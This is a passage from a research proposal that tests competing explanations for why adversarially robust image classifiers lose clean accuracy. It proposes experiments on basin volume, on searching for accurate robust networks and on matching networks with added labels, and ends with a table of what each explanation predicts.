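Trained networks may also differ from the ones being counted. In *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and colleagues (2023) explain that algorithms for binary perceptrons tend to find rare solutions in dense clusters, whose test error differs from that of typical solutions. Researchers could check for this by repeatedly flipping a random 1%, say, of a network's weights and recording how often it still fits the training images, with and without attacks. This would also test the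 worse-generalisation explanation, which predicts that robust networks that still fit more often after these flips are more accurate on clean images.

Finally, PGD sometimes misses a successful attack, so the count can include networks that withstand PGD but aren't robust, and these may outnumber the robust ones. After the run, researchers can test a sample of the counted networks at each accuracy level with stronger attacks and reduce the count by the share that fail.

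A single-layer network avoids this problem. As in the earlier perceptron calculation, an ℓ2 attack with budget ε lowers the margin by exactly ε, so there is no need to search for attacks. We can also build a problem with a known solution that is both accurate and robust. To do this, we label random inputs with a random "teacher" network and keep only the inputs it classifies with a margin of at least 1, about 32% of them. The teacher is then perfectly accurate on the remaining inputs, even under an ℓ2 attack with budget 1.

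With 784 weights and 100 training examples, about 10^156 weight settings on average would withstand all the attacks but do no better than chance on new inputs. With 300 examples, the expected number of such settings is below one, while the teacher still fits perfectly. We shouldn't trust a counting method on images if it can't reproduce these figures.

Pakman's smallest MNIST network has 75,958 weights, and its run with 600 training images took 304 hours. Adding a ten-step attack would make the run about 2.7 times as long, or around five weeks, if the walk took the same number of steps. The increase isn't larger because only the training images need attacks, and the 10,000 test images already account for most of the computation. The method is far from practical for standard networks with continuous weights.

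### Searching for accurate robust networks

The missed-solution explanation can be true only if there is a network that is accurate and robust and fits the training images well. Researchers could search for one by starting from either an accurate network or a robust one.

From an accurate ordinary network, they would lower the adversarial loss while keeping the clean loss below a fixed limit and penalising distance from the starting weights. From a robust network, they would lower the clean loss while holding the adversarial loss fixed. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_a the gradient of the adversarial loss. If following g_c downhill would raise the adversarial loss, researchers can replace it with

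> g = g_c − (g_c · g_a / ‖g_a‖²) g_a

A small step against g leaves the adversarial loss unchanged to first order, but curvature can still raise it, so each step must be checked and sometimes corrected.

Many robust networks already classify nearly all their clean training images correctly, so the search has to improve accuracy on other images. It can use a large extra set, because this stage only tests whether a better solution exists. The adversarial loss on the original 50,000 images must stay as low as that of the ordinary robust network. Otherwise the training loss alone would explain why training finds the less accurate solution. The final accuracy should be measured on test images that were not used in the search.

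Even after finding such a network, researchers could blame volume only if its basin, measured on the original adversarial loss surface, were smaller than the one training normally finds. If the basin is the same size or larger, training missed the network for some other reason, such as a poor starting point. If the search succeeds close to the robust network and without extra images, adversarial training was probably imposing more invariance than necessary.

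Researchers could then resume adversarial training from the new network, using only the original images. If its accuracy returns to the old level at a high learning rate but not at a low one, the solution is probably sharp in at least a few directions. This is weaker evidence about volume, because a single steep direction can push the weights out of a basin that is wide in all the others.

If a search fails to find an accurate robust network, that is weak evidence that none exists unless the same search can find one that is known to exist. To test the search, researchers could take any robust network and relabel all the images, including the test images, with its predictions. They would then remove the images on which an attack changes the network's prediction, so that the network is perfectly accurate on the remaining images and robust against that attack. If a search from other starting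 points finds a similarly good solution to this new problem but fails on the real labels, an accurate robust solution to the real problem is less likely to exist.

This experiment holds the training loss fixed. The search should be judged by accuracy rather than clean loss, which can fall just because the network becomes more confident. It should also hold robust accuracy under AutoAttack fixed, because a search that uses PGD may find weights that resist only PGD. Distances between networks should be measured relative to the size of each layer. The experiment is feasible with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where each search would take about as much compute as one or two adversarial training runs. It makes sense to run it early because it is the least compute-intensive way to challenge the missed-solution explanation.

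### Matching robust and ordinary networks by volume

If small basins make robust networks inaccurate, an ordinary network with an equally small basin should be about as inaccurate. Researchers can shrink an ordinary network's basin by adding training images, with either correct or wrong labels.

All the networks would share a core set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. One group would train on it adversarially and another normally. A third would train normally on the core set plus wrongly labelled images, and a fourth would do the same with correctly labelled ones. Researchers would measure every basin on the clean loss surface of the core set, and adjust the number of added images until the basin volumes match those of the robust networks. The proportion of wrong labels could range from 1%, below the 3% that made a visible difference for Fan and colleagues, to 30%. Their power law can't predict how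 many correctly labelled images to add, because it describes each network on the loss surface of its own training set.

The added wrong labels must stay the same throughout training so that the network memorises them. Stutz and colleagues list label noise among the techniques that gave adversarially trained networks flatter minima, so noise that a network does not memorise may flatten minima instead of sharpening them.

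The basins are matched closely enough if their average radii differ by less than the spread between random seeds. An exact match in volume is impossible, because a tiny difference in radius makes an enormous difference in volume. If the robust networks have larger clean basins than the ordinary ones, matching is unnecessary, because small clean basins could not be causing the robust networks' errors.

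Two ordinary networks with the same volume will differ in accuracy, because added correct images should raise it and wrong labels should lower it, so even a good match will not give a simple yes or no. The comparison using wrong labels is more favourable to the worse-generalisation explanation. Suppose wrong labels shrink the radius by 5% and lower clean accuracy by two points, while adversarial training shrinks the radius by the same amount but lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Volume could then account for at most about two of the ten points, and probably fewer, since wrong labels also reduce accuracy in other ways.

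Comparing the networks' errors would also help. A network that has memorised wrong labels should make different mistakes when the wrong labels and the training images change, whereas the robust networks of Yu and colleagues mostly made the same ones. If this difference persists at equal basin volume, the two kinds of network are probably inaccurate for different reasons.

Budgets of up to 4/255 would make it easier to match the training loss, since small residual networks can still fit every clean training image. Researchers should stop training when the networks reach the same clean loss on the core set. The controls for confidence and rescaling are the same as in the experiment that varies data and budget. Networks with up to a few million weights are practical, and the other 45,000 training images allow a tenfold increase in data.

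### What each explanation predicts

The table divides the by-product explanation by what lowers accuracy. A shortage of data and missed solutions can both lower it, because too little data lets many bad solutions fit, and volume may then determine which of them training finds.

| Explanation | Varying data and budget | Counting binary networks | Searching for accurate robust networks | Matching by volume |
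|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed solutions | No steady link between volume and accuracy at a fixed budget and dataset size; better solutions from larger datasets have smaller basins | Accurate robust settings exist but are very rare, and trained networks resemble the common ones | Search succeeds, and the new network has a smaller basin | No clear prediction |
| Worse generalisation | Larger basins go with higher clean accuracy, even at equal training loss and confidence | Robust settings with more neighbours are more accurate | Any more accurate robust network has a larger basin | Robust networks are about as accurate as ordinary ones with wrong labels |
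| By-product: robustness rules out useful features | No link with volume; accuracy loss remains at every dataset size | No robust settings above a certain clean accuracy | Search fails on real labels but succeeds on the relabelled images | Robust networks are less accurate and repeat the same mistakes |
| By-product: too little data | No link with volume; accuracy loss shrinks as data grows, even if basins shrink too | Typical robust settings become more accurate as data grows | Search succeeds only with extra images, whatever the basin size | Robust networks are less accurate, but the difference shrinks with a larger core set |
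| By-product: more invariance than necessary | No link with volume; accuracy loss grows with the budget | Typical robust settings are more accurate than trained ones | Search succeeds near the robust network without extra images, and the basin need not shrink | Robust networks are less accurate, mainly on images close to another class |
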